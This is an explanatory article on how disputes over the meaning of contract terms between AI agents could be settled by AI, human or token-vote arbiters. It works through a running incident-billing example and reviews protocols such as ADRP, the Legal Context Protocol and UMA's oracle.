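# Third-party arbiters for disputed terms in agreements between AI agents

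## Why agents would let a third party decide what a term means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan and act for a person or an organisation, called its principal, by searching, writing, buying and selling. When two agents make an agreement, its words have to keep their meaning for as long as the agreement runs. But the people who run agents routinely replace the model inside them, and a new model may read the same words differently. An arbiter is a third party whose reading of a disputed word both sides agreed in advance to accept. It may be another language model, a panel of models, a panel of people, or a vote among the holders of a tradable token.

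Suppose agent B sells agent A reports of "distinct security incidents" at $10 each. When they sign the agreement, both agents count incidents the same way. Then A's principal moves A to a newer model, which groups related failures. If one stolen password opens three servers, B still counts three incidents, but A now counts one. B counts 1,000 incidents in total and asks for $10,000, while A counts 860 and offers $8,600. The $1,400 difference depends on what "distinct" means. Neither agent is cheating, and a security professional could defend either count.

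### What proof can settle

Most tools for making agents trustworthy to each other produce proof. A digital signature shows that a party approved an exact text and that nobody has altered it since. A log shows which reports B sent and when. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* page describes, lets an agent find the legal terms that apply to a deal and ties them to a record of the transaction. If all of these work perfectly, they prove that 1,000 reports arrived under the signed terms, which A never denied. A's complaint is that 140 of the reports describe incidents it has already paid for, and no signature or log can settle that. Settling it requires interpreting a term, which *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft dispute protocol for agents, also distinguishes from proving an action.

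Formal proof cannot settle what every term means. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to every action a formal proof that the action keeps the contract, and a checking program blocks any action whose proof fails. In the paper's example, where a travel agency's agent books a family's trip, the checker can enforce a budget of 2,000 euros or a rule that the passport goes only to the consulate, but it has no formula for whether a hotel suits a family. For such clauses the parties appoint what the paper calls an expert, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. In the incident deal, a checker could likewise confirm that A pays $10 times the number of distinct incidents, but it would still need to be given that number.

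The trouble comes from a difference in ontology, the set of concepts an agent uses to sort the world into kinds of thing. Sometimes an ontology is an explicit file. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on industrial AI, reports that on a platform where several agents analysed data together, nothing kept them on the same version of their domain definitions, so one could work from version 1 of the hierarchy of stations while another worked from version 2. An engineer can compare two files, but most of a language model's ontology is in the numerical weights that training produced, where a trading partner cannot read it.

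Ontology drift is a change in an agent's concepts that alters which cases a term covers. The obvious cause is a new model version, meaning a release with its own weights. The principal may not choose when the version changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that the deploying institution's ordinary change control doesn't catch a provider's release, because the institution didn't make the change.

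In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "semantic divergence" for the wider condition in which agents share a vocabulary but attach different meanings to it. A field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the two sides of a transaction. They call the resulting failure silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation, and they note that a common message format does not resolve differences in what the fields mean. One of their remedies is a dispute clause that fixes an authoritative reading. Without one, both principals can sincerely insist that their own agents acted correctly.

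### Why the parties would accept a ruling

A and B have alternatives to a third party, but these fall short. They could have written a longer definition, such as "incidents with a common cause count once". That would have settled this dispute, but the two agents counted incidents the same way at signing, so they had little reason to think of it. The longer definition also relies on the term "common cause", whose meaning can also drift.

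One side could also defer to the other. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a rule. When two agents have come to use a term differently, the one with more decided judgements on record sets the meaning and the other adopts it. That may be enough among agents with a common purpose. But in a sale where every extra incident costs the buyer $10, the buyer has a clear reason to refuse. A principal could still sue, though few would over $1,400.

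The case for an arbiter is strongest on the day of signing, when neither side knows whose model will change or in which direction. An update could just as well have made B split incidents more finely and bill for more of them. Both can therefore want a neutral procedure as insurance. Once the bill exists, they no longer share that interest, because A would prefer an arbiter who groups related failures and B would prefer one who does not, so the agreement has to name the arbiter at the start.

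In the dispute between A and B, A would pay the undisputed $8,600. The other $1,400 would stay in escrow, held by a third party or a program until someone settles the dispute. The arbiter would receive the record, which is the agreement text, the evidence and the arguments that the parties allow it to see. It would then give a binding ruling on whether the term covers the case. Here, it would decide whether three break-ins through one stolen password are one distinct incident or three. It would not need to work out who sent what, because the log already records that. But an arbiter that is itself a language model can drift too, so delegation may only move the problem to the arbiter.

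### Arbitration and oracles

Letting a third party decide what a term means has precedents in commercial arbitration and expert determination. In commercial arbitration, companies agree in their contract that a private decision-maker will settle their disputes in place of a court. The American Arbitration Association's standard clause sends "any controversy or claim" arising from the contract to arbitration, and allows any court with jurisdiction to enter the award as a judgment. Expert determination is narrower. The parties ask a specialist to decide one technical question, such as the value of a block of shares or the grade of a cargo of wheat, and leave the rest of the contract alone. "How many distinct incidents are in this log?" is a similarly narrow question. A 2025 draft protocol for agent disputes at the IETF, which develops internet standards, already lists expert determination alongside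 binding arbitration. Agents can borrow the practice of consenting in advance from this tradition, as well as its long experience in reasoning about wording.

Agents cannot borrow everything that supports human arbitration. A human arbitrator shares a language with the people who wrote "distinct" and can ask them what they meant. Courts enforce the arbitrator's award, including across borders under the New York Convention, the UN treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Courts also supervise arbitration. Steptoe's *Tips for Drafting Arbitration Clauses in Smart Contracts* notes that a court at the seat of the arbitration can set an award aside on local grounds. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* acknowledges that existing systems depend on knowing who is taking part, understanding their intent and holding them accountable, and that AI agents fit none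 of this neatly. Courts can still reach the people or companies the agents act for, but they can reach the agents only through them. And if a different model now answers for agent A, its account of what A meant at signing is poor evidence.

The other ancestor comes from blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep in common. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that, as the arbitration provider JAMS explains, executes set terms automatically when specific criteria are met. It can hold money in escrow and pay it out without anyone's permission, but it has no access to information outside the ledger. If a payment depends on the price of the euro or on whether a flight landed, a mechanism called an oracle has to bring the answer in. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extends the idea to judgement. Because a smart contract cannot assess the meaning or quality of complex work, an AI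 judge could check the work against the contract's constraints and return a pass or a fail, on which the program then acts. This appeals to B because, if B wins, the $1,400 moves at once, whether or not A cooperates.

Most oracles report facts, though, which are easier to check than meanings. If one source misstates the price of the euro, comparing it with ten others will reveal the error. Nobody publishes a data feed on whether three break-ins count as one incident. Asking more reporters produces a tally of opinions, and a reporter who honestly disagrees with the majority can look exactly like one who was bribed.

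### How far agents use arbiters in late 2026

Some trade between agents has had no protection. The proposers of a standard called ERC-8183 described more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, calls the figure unaudited but indicative. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) drafted the standard for the Ethereum blockchain in *ERC-8183*. Under it, a client puts the budget for a job into escrow, and only an evaluator can mark the submitted work completed. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, World Chain has adopted the standard, and BNB Chain's toolkit for agents combines it with dispute resolution based on the oracle UMA.

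That evaluator is an arbiter that can only attest completion or rejection, which is a bad fit for a dispute over 140 reports in 1,000. Abba Baba, a start-up that runs escrow for agents, says its AI rulings can also divide the money by percentage. Its default window for raising a dispute is five minutes, which is long enough to notice a missing file but probably too short to notice that a word's meaning has shifted.

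The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reported that a consortium of 27 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents, on 10 July 2026. The GenLayer Foundation leads the effort. GenLayer's own design can escalate a dispute to as many as 1,500 AI validators for a verdict within minutes, though Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* described the system as not yet live. Established institutions have kept people in charge. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a panel of arbitrators whose field includes agentic commerce. The association also offers an AI Arbitrator for some two-party disputes argued only on documents, in which software analyses the submissions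 and a human issues the award.

Actual use seems more limited than this list of launches suggests. Reid and colleagues note that Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but that humans still negotiate on the suppliers' side. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with separate registries for agents' identity, their reputation and the validation of their work, and found no live deployment of the validation registry on the blockchains it covered. Published rulings on disputes between two agents over what a word covers are hard to find.

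Evidence on the drift itself is also indirect. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona, memory and rules, then pressed them to break policy in 12 regulated fields, over 5,760 runs. Restarting the same model made no significant difference. Swapping one model for another changed the share of compliant decisions by 3.3, 2.5 and 0.7 percentage points for the three pairs. The smallest change is within the noise, the middle one is only just outside it, and the paper does not correct for testing several pairs. Another finding matters more for an agreement. Every model in every run professed a strong commitment to the rules beforehand, so an operator who only asked the models about their commitment would not have noticed a difference. Still, the experiment swapped models from different families and measured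 how well they obeyed rules under pressure, rather than how broadly they interpret a term.

Schoenegger and colleagues come closer. They show two agents the same events, ask each whether a term applies, and certify the term for shared use only if the agents rarely contradict each other. In a simulation with six colour words, they altered one agent partway through. Disagreement on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then fell back to about 2% after a retest removed the word that had drifted. They also trained two copies of a small language model to label online content differently. Only two of six labels passed certification, and using only those two cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. Some agreements can't drop a disputed word, however; a seller of incident reports could hardly stop using "incident". The researchers also created the differences deliberately in both experiments. There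 seems to be no published study that updates one of two agents with an existing agreement and records whether both still apply the agreement's terms to the same cases, so nobody can yet say how common disputes like the one between A and B will be.

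## What the clause naming an arbiter has to settle

A and B could write "an AI arbiter will decide any dispute about the meaning of this agreement" and still get two rulings on the same bill, because that sentence lets each of them put a different question to a different model. *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (Shavell, 2006) helps show what is missing. It treats interpretation as a function that takes the contract the parties wrote and returns the contract that actually governs them.

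For a dispute over one word the output is smaller: either the word covers the case or it doesn't. Five inputs determine the answer:

ruling = R(term, case, record, standard, arbiter)

The standard of interpretation specifies whose meaning counts and from what date. The arbiter is an input because two arbiters, or two versions of one model, may disagree when given the same papers. If the clause leaves any of the five inputs open, each side has a reason to fill it in to suit itself once money is at stake.

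### The five inputs in the dispute between A and B

The clause first has to settle how the disputed term is identified. A thinks the dispute is about "distinct". B can reply that it is about "reports", because the price is $10 per report, A received 1,000 of them, and "distinct" only describes their subject. An arbiter who accepts B's framing awards B the full $10,000 without considering how to count break-ins. The clause should therefore require the complaining side to quote the disputed words and ask a question to which each side's position is a possible answer, such as "Do reports 41, 42 and 43 describe one distinct security incident, or three?"

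That question covers only one case, though. B billed $30 for the three servers breached with one stolen password, and A would pay $10, so the ruling settles only $20 of the disputed $1,400. The other $1,380 may depend on different kinds of events, such as a software flaw that two intruders used a week apart or one fraudulent email that caught ten employees, and the arbiter could rule for A on the password but against A on the email. The parties can sort the reports into types and ask the arbiter about one of each, or they can ask for a general rule and apply it themselves, though they may disagree about how to read that rule too.

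The evidence an arbiter sees can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the question. Suppose that B billed per server for two months before A's update, and A paid. Those invoices are good evidence of what both sides took "distinct" to mean, but an arbiter who sees only the contract has just the word's dictionary meaning to go on. Shavell considers evidence from outside the contract, such as the history of the negotiations or the usual practice of the trade, and concludes that the parties, not the court, should decide whether to use it. They should decide at signing, because once the bill arrives B will want the old invoices included and A will want them excluded.

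If the clause omits the standard of interpretation, so that the arbiter doesn't know whether to apply a term's meaning at signing or its current meaning, the omission can decide the whole case. At signing both agents counted three incidents, so the meaning at signing gives B the $1,400. A and B no longer share a current meaning, so an arbiter applying that standard has to look elsewhere, perhaps to how security firms now count, and A might win. The choice is easy to overlook because the two standards agree on the day of signing. The current meaning is sometimes the better choice, as in a three-year agreement to report "known malware", which presumably should follow the list of malware as it grows. The parties can choose a standard for each term, fixing the meaning of "distinct" at signing and letting the meaning of "known malware" change.

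Finally, a clause that names a model without its version lets each side pick the version that favors it. If the provider has released an update since signing, A can consult one version and B the other, and each can show that it followed the clause. The prompt matters as much as the version. A model told to count root causes will probably agree with A, and the same model told to count affected systems will probably agree with B. A pinned model prevents both problems, because the agreement fixes its exact version, prompt and settings. With a human panel, the parties would instead fix who may serve and how members are chosen.

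A clause for the incident deal could fill in all five inputs like this (an illustration, not a tested form):

> Either party may ask the arbiter whether the reports listed in its notice describe one "distinct security incident" or several. The answer applies to every report of the same type. The arbiter sees this agreement, the listed reports, all invoices paid before the notice, and one statement of up to 2,000 words from each party. The arbiter interprets the phrase as both parties understood it on the date of signing, as the twelve attached reference cases show. The arbiter is the model, version, prompt and settings in Annex B.

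Reference cases are worked examples with agreed answers, which the parties store with the agreement. A clause can narrow disagreement, but the parties could still dispute its wording, including the phrase "same type".

### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, step by step

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) is a detailed attempt to write such a clause in a form that software can read and act on. Stone, of SwarmSync.AI, posted the current version on 4 September 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and this version expires on 8 March 2027. For now it covers only deals between businesses in the United States.

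**Sorting the dispute.** ADRP separates cryptographic disputes from semantic ones. Software can resolve a cryptographic dispute by checking the signed records for problems such as a failed signature, an agent whose authority had expired, or timestamps that are out of order. No arbiter may hear these disputes. Semantic disputes must go to an arbiter. They include disputes over work that fails the agreed criteria, criteria that are missing or ambiguous, and work that complies formally but is no use to the buyer. A's complaint would carry the code for ambiguity. Each filing must state its class, and the software must reject or reclassify it if the evidence doesn't match.

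The parties can keep some matters from going to the arbiter by attaching automatic checks to the order. In the incident deal, software could confirm at delivery that each report contains a date and a server name. The draft also lets the parties mark a criterion for review, which they could do for "distinct".

The number of disputes that would be left over is uncertain. Stone writes that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a service in which jurors decide disputes over blockchain deals, depend on ambiguous specifications, but cites only Kleros's home page. The draft also contains two estimates of the chance that a typical order will have adequate criteria, 35–45% and 25%. Both came from software agents on a panel whose brainstorming session Stone turned into the protocol, so they are model-generated guesses, not measurements.

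**Consenting in advance.** Each principal signs an Arbitration Mandate when it deploys its agent. The mandate has ten required fields. Apart from an identifier, the principal's identity and its signature, they cover:

- the web address of the pool of arbiters
- the governing law
- the fee schedule
- the deal values at which different procedures apply
- the size of an appeal panel, normally five
- the language of the proceedings
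- what happens to the money if the arbiter misses its deadline

The agent's credential then carries a hash of the mandate. The hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the mandate's text, and it changes if the text does. A principal may replace its mandate at any time, but the old one still applies to deals already under way.

The term, the case and the record reach the arbiter later, through the filing and the evidence. The mandate has no field for a standard of interpretation, and its field for the arbiter holds only the web address of a pool. The hash protects that address, but the list of arbiters behind it and the versions of their models can still change. Each AI arbiter holds a credential describing its model, but the parties learn which arbiter they have only after the dispute has begun. A's principal and B's principal also sign separate mandates, and the draft has no rule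 for reconciling them if they differ, for example over what to do with the money when a ruling is late.

**Filing and assignment.** An agent that suspects a problem can raise a flag, but only its principal can file a dispute and pay the fee. The protocol then assigns an arbiter at random, whereas other selection rules give the parties more say. It uses a verifiable random function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards, and starts it from the hash of the filing. Both sides can then submit evidence, up to 20 files and 10 megabytes in total. If they submitted all 1,000 reports, each could take up about 10 kilobytes, enough for a few pages of plain text but not for screenshots. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can remove one unnoticed.

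**The ruling.** The arbiter can release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split the sum. The signed ruling points to the original proof of delivery and supersedes it without erasing it. Anyone who later works out where the money should go follows the latest valid ruling, provided that its arbiter had authority when signing. If a registry withdraws an arbiter's credential in May, a ruling the arbiter signed in April still stands. Since the signing time decides which ruling prevails, someone could profit by falsifying it, so Stone suggests that a group of independent timestamping services certify the time.

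Payment software can check a ruling offline. It verifies one arbiter's credential and signature and confirms that the shares add up to the whole, but it does not count a panel's votes. The parameter table gives the panel as "3 of 5" and separately requires a supermajority of four out of five for an "override", and the draft does not explain how these fit together. The ruling also includes only a hash of the arbiter's reasons, whereas the 2025 IETF draft on agent disputes provides for each award to be issued in two formats, one for software and one for people.

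The reasons also affect later cases, because later arbiters must look up earlier rulings on orders built from the same template and either cite them or explain why the new case differs. If B sells to hundreds of buyers on one template, the first ruling on "distinct" could shape what the word means in all of their orders.

The smallest deals settle immediately and cannot be disputed. The others fall into two tiers, and orders above $1,000 always go in the upper tier.

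| | Middle tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiters | AI panel | Human panel, optional legal review |
| Time to open a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of deal value, $1–$100 | 10% of deal value, $50–$1,000 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Escrow hold | 7 days | 21 days |

A filer who wins gets the whole fee back, one who loses after raising a new and genuine point gets half back, and a frivolous filer gets nothing back. The arbiters earn 2% of the deal's value from the loser's escrow. An appeal costs one and a half times the original rate and goes to five arbiters from another part of the pool. Four of the five must agree, and their ruling is final.

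These rules make it surprisingly important whether A and B's deal counts as one order or 1,000 separate sales. If the 1,000 reports are one $10,000 order, humans hear the case and A's principal must put up $1,000 to contest $1,400. An appeal would cost $1,500, more than the sum in dispute, unless the $1,000 ceiling also applies to appeals. If each report is its own $10 sale, AI panels hear the case at $1 per filing, but A would need 140 filings, and separate random draws could send identical questions to panels that count differently. The 72 hours for disputing the early reports would probably have run out before anyone compared totals. To deter harassment, Stone also suggests limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days, which would allow five filings on 1,000 transactions.

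**When the arbiter is late.** The draft contradicts itself about what happens if the arbiter misses the deadline. Its parameter table refunds the buyer. Its text recommends holding the money and assigning the case to another panel, and allows a refund only if the parties chose one beforehand. Stone's April 2026 version prescribed a refund in both places, and the September revision changed only the text. The new text is the better rule, because under the old one a buyer could get a refund by overloading the arbiter, without winning the dispute. But a developer who builds from the table will return the $1,400 to A, while one who builds from the text will keep it in escrow. A signed mandate should state explicitly which rule applies and who takes over the case.

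A case in Stone shows how much the missing standard of interpretation matters. A small business tells its agent to book a hotel in "Portland", meaning Oregon, and the agent books a $250 room in Maine. The AI panel finds the agent's choice reasonable, but because the business intended Oregon, it awards the business $175 and leaves the hotel $75. The hotel had supplied the room that the agent booked, and nothing in the example suggests that it could have known about Oregon. If the mandate had required the panel to read "Portland" as a reasonable seller would, the hotel would have had a strong claim to the full $250. If it had required the panel to follow the buyer's private intention, the business could have asked for a full refund. The panel's split looks like a compromise between these two standards, when nobody had chosen either.

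### The Legal Context Protocol and Circle's plan

The Legal Context Protocol addresses a different part of the problem, which is that agents trading at scale may leave partial or conflicting records of which terms they accepted, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The association and the blockchain firm Integra Ledger launched the protocol on 24 June 2026, with Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors.

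A seller adopts the Legal Context Protocol by placing a small file at a fixed address on its website. The pre-launch specification, *The Standard*, requires only one field in the file, the address of the legal terms. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may hold interests in the projects it covers, describes the launched version the same way. At the stronger levels, the seller quotes a hash of the terms before payment. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two differ. If they match, it saves a copy and pays, and the hash goes into the payment record. If B later produced a contract with "distinct" crossed out, A could prove that it was not the one they had signed.

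The protocol can settle the exact wording of the term, supply a reliable piece of the record, and carry the clause that names the arbiter. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, another part of the pre-launch draft, describes an optional entry that gives the method of dispute resolution, the jurisdiction and a contact, plus a hash and a web address for the full clause. The entry can also link to a provider's catalogue, from which an agent could assemble a custom clause. A and B could publish their five-input paragraph this way, and neither could alter it unnoticed. But the protocol does not check that the clause is complete, and a seller can comply without naming an arbiter.

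Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, an early draft from March 2026, made dispute resolution a basic part of the protocol. It allowed automatic rulings below a threshold that the seller had to disclose, with $1,000 as its example, and required a route to a human-led process for larger cases. The launched version leaves the procedure to the parties, which makes it much easier to adopt, and Four Pillars lists the near-zero cost of adoption among the conditions in its favour. The same analysis identifies as a weakness that sellers must do the work now but benefit only in the rare event of a dispute.

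Circle, which issues the dollar-backed digital currency USDC, has described a system closer to a court. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reported on an October interview in which Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, outlined the system for Arc, the company's blockchain. AI jurors or arbitrators would assess contested work alongside human arbitrators and decide whether to release the payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, in which participants put up money that they can lose. ADRP's current version avoids staked tokens, partly because US law might treat them as securities. Circle's outline leaves out which record the jurors would see, what standard they would apply and which models they would be, so the system can't yet be tested against the incident dispute.

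The three projects are at different stages. Arc itself is running, and Roberts's *The corporate blockchain wars are heating up as Circle's Arc goes live* (2026) reported its public launch in September. The jury is only a plan. In early November, Circle was still working on a part of Arc for agents that would include identity checks, user mandates and activity records (EconoTimes, *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*, 2026). ADRP is a specification, and Stone requires a 90-day trial without real stakes before general release, partly to learn whether arbiters can meet their deadlines. The American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* confirms that the Legal Context Protocol is available now, with a specification and working code. A business that wants a usable clause today can publish the association's standard arbitration clause through the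 protocol, and a human arbitrator would then decide what "distinct" means.

### When leaving a word to the arbiter pays

A and B could avoid much of this by defining "distinct" more precisely. Economists who study incomplete contracts, which don't spell out what should happen in every situation, have explained why people often choose not to.

In Shavell's model, every term costs something to write, so the parties save money by writing fewer and broader ones. Someone renovating a kitchen specifies an oak floor and does not add "unless a shortage delays the oak by six months, in which case maple". If the shortage comes, a court can infer that the customer would prefer another hardwood to a six-month wait. Shavell proves that, in the model, some method of interpretation is always better than enforcing contracts exactly as written, because a court can at least fill gaps in a way that spares some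 parties the cost of writing. It should usually fill a gap as most parties would want, so that only the minority has to write a special term. Likewise, if a public ruling on "distinct" matched what most buyers and sellers of incident reports want, only the minority would have to write their own definition.

The model only partly supports using arbiters for agents. It assumes that the contract's language is clear and that the parties failed to provide for some events, whereas A and B disagree about the language itself. It also assumes that the parties know the method of interpretation in advance, that the court commits to it and that using it is free. But an arbiter model that its provider can update isn't committed to one method unless the parties pin its version, and arbiters charge fees.

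Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare the front-end cost of negotiating precise terms with the back-end cost of arguing later about what a vague term requires. If a contract calls for a widget "weighing ten pounds", a court has little to decide except what the widget weighed, but if it calls for one "of merchantable quality", the court must decide which facts show quality. With a vague term, the parties pay the back-end cost only if a dispute arises and they fail to settle it, and the court has the benefit of hindsight. A precise term is better when the parties know something at signing that a court would struggle to learn later. Scott and Triantis infer that cheaper enforcement should lead to vaguer contracts.

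Cheap AI arbiters would seem to encourage agents to leave terms vague, but the same models also make precise terms cheaper to draft, and it isn't obvious which cost will fall faster. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?* draws on work by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, who treat a contract's precision as something to optimise, like video resolution. On their account, even billion-dollar contracts keep phrases such as "best efforts" because making them more precise would cost more than it saved.

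A simple rule makes the comparison concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Leave the word to the arbiter if

q(f + eL) < w + mM

The left side is the expected cost of delegating, where q is the chance of a dispute, f is the arbiter's fee, e is the chance that the ruling is wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong ruling. The right side is the expected cost of precision, where w is the cost of writing the precise term, m is the chance that the term later fits badly, and M is the loss if it does.

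Suppose A and B estimate a 5% chance of a dispute, a $20 arbiter's fee per dispute and a 12% chance that the arbiter rules wrongly. Writing the precise term costs $15, and it has a 2% chance of fitting badly. A wrong ruling or a badly fitting term would cost $1,400. The expected cost of delegating is 0.05 × ($20 + $168) = $9.40, against $15 + $28 = $43 for the precise term, so they should leave "distinct" to the arbiter. If the chance of a dispute is 25%, delegating costs $47 and the precise term is cheaper. The two cost the same at about 23%.

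With disputes this rare, the arbiter's accuracy hardly affects the choice. At a 5% chance of a dispute, the error rate would have to reach 60% before the precise term became cheaper. The fee can matter more. Under ADRP's schedule for a $10,000 order, the arbiters take $200, and the filer forfeits another $500 if it loses on a genuine point. If the filer wins half the time, that averages $450 per dispute, and the precise term is cheaper once the chance of a dispute exceeds about 7%. Reuse also makes the precise term more attractive. If B sells on the same template 100 times, the $15 drafting cost falls to 15 cents per deal, and with the $20 fee the break-even chance of a dispute falls from 23% to about 15%.

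The rule also leaves open whose losses count. When an arbiter wrongly gives B $1,400, A loses what B gains, so their joint loss is less than $1,400 and consists of side effects, such as B learning that splitting incidents is profitable. The same is true of a precise term that fits badly. If each mistake costs the pair less than $1,000, delegating is cheaper even at a 25% chance of a dispute. Two agents considering their joint costs could therefore rationally choose the vague word, even if each would prefer the definition when considering only its own risk.

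Thomas makes a related objection to the whole theory in *Rational Contract Design*. The theory assumes that the parties weigh costs together, but in practice they negotiate against each other. B, who gains from a generous count, might resist a definition that would save both sides money overall. Thomas also reports that practising lawyers barely know the theory. Software agents could run the calculation before signing, which few lawyers do, but they would still be working for opposite sides.

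A mixture is often best. A and B could write "break-ins through one stolen password count once", leave other kinds of incident to the arbiter, and let the arbiter set the sentence aside where it clearly doesn't fit. Suppose this sentence costs $15 and cuts the chance of a dispute from 25% to 5%. If the arbiter also handles the 2% of cases where the sentence fits badly, the expected cost is $15 + 0.07 × $188, or about $28, which is less than either $43 or $47. But if the arbiter can set clear terms aside, a losing party has a reason to contest them. Shavell suggests an "I really mean it" option, with which the parties can tell the court to enforce a particular term exactly as written. B would presumably want to use it for the $10 price, and both sides might want to use it for the name of the arbiter.

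## How human panels and token votes settle disputed wording

There are almost no public rulings on disputes between AI agents over a word, but people have taken disputes over single words to standing arbiters for years, often with far more than $1,400 at stake. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders bet on questions such as whether a company will sell an asset by a given date. When they disagree about the answer, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. Kleros sends disputes to jurors drawn at random from people who have staked its token. Committees of banks and investment firms decide whether an event triggers a payout on credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default.

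### UMA: an answer stands unless someone challenges it

A Polymarket question has two tokens, "Yes" and "No". The winning token pays $1 and the losing one pays nothing. Each market has written rules that name the source of the answer, the end date and the treatment of edge cases. To apply them, Polymarket uses UMA's "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone puts up money against it. Polymarket's documentation gives these steps:

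1. A proposer picks the winning answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. After a first challenge, a new proposal opens a second round with its own challenge window.
4. After a second challenge, traders and voters argue for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server. Token holders then vote, which takes about 48 hours.
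5. The market pays out according to the vote, four to six days after the process began.

A proposer who wins the vote gets the bond back plus half of the challenger's, according to Polymarket.

To vote, holders lock up tokens as a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. They submit a hash of their choice during the first 24 hours and reveal the choice during the next 24. UMA explains that this prevents anyone from seeing how others are voting until the reveal begins. UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the thresholds that applied when the current voting system started in 2023. Voters had to use at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all staked tokens had to back one answer. A vote that missed either threshold moved to the next round, and after four such failures the question could be dropped without an answer.

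A voter who voted against the majority or did not vote lost 0.1% of their stake for each vote, and the voters in the majority shared the proceeds. OpenZeppelin (2022), a firm that audits blockchain code, described this penalty as a transfer between voters.

The system has become less open since then. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a managed version that lets Polymarket set the bond, the length of the challenge window and the list of people who may propose. UMA's voters passed it on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. Anyone may still challenge a proposal, but Polymarket decides market by market whether the list applies, so its documentation is only partly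 right that "anyone can propose".

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with the month before. The comparison covers only two months, and the mix of markets may also have changed. The proposer list also selects for people whose past proposals matched the final outcomes. For a football score, that favors people who check the score, but when the wording is vague it may favor people who are good at guessing how UMA's voters will read it.

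Code written in 2026 gives appointed people more power. In a March audit, OpenZeppelin (2026) described a version in which only appointed "resolvers" can finalise an answer, and a separate component in which a council can rule before the token holders, who cannot reverse its ruling. A July audit by OpenZeppelin describes a way for Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator to enter a result directly. It also notes that, as in the older contracts, the first challenged proposal still goes to a token vote, but the market ignores the result and follows the replacement round. The audits don't establish which markets run this code. Still, a clause that named "a UMA vote" as arbiter would leave out several people who might decide the case.

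### Paying voters to match one another

UMA and Kleros both use an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't talk to each other will often both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because each expects the other to go there. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed an oracle called SchellingCoin that would use focal points to collect facts. Participants would secretly report a number, such as the price of ether in dollars, and the program would pay those whose reports fell in the middle half. If they couldn't coordinate on a lie, each would do best to report the true price, because the others would probably report it too.

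Suppose UMA's voters had to decide whether three break-ins through one stolen password are one incident or three. One voter has staked 10,000 tokens, and 20% of all staked tokens end up in the minority or unused. At a 0.1% penalty, this voter loses 10 tokens if they are on the losing side and gains 2.5 tokens, their share of what the others lose, if they are on the winning side.

| This voter's choice | Most stake backs "one" | Most stake backs "three" |
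|---|---|---|
| "One" | +2.5 | −10 |
| "Three" | −10 | +2.5 |

The voter's own reading of "distinct" has no effect on these payoffs. A voter who believes the right answer is "three" but sees a 70% chance that most others will choose "one" expects to lose 1.25 tokens by voting "one" and 6.25 by voting "three", so they do better by voting against their own reading. Whichever answer everyone expects, nobody gains by voting for the other. The payments reward accuracy only when voters expect each other to choose the plain reading.

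UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* argues that voters who can't see each other's choices have to rely on their own judgement, which makes the combined result more truthful. But secrecy hides only the current ballot, so voters can still see earlier rulings, the market price and the arguments on Discord, any of which can indicate how the majority will vote.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that the token loses value if people stop trusting the oracle. This gives every holder another reason to want true answers, but a weaker reason to cast an unpopular vote, because a small holder's vote rarely changes the result and an unpopular one always risks the penalty. The penalty is also small, so a voter who has bet on the market may care much more about the bet.

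### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

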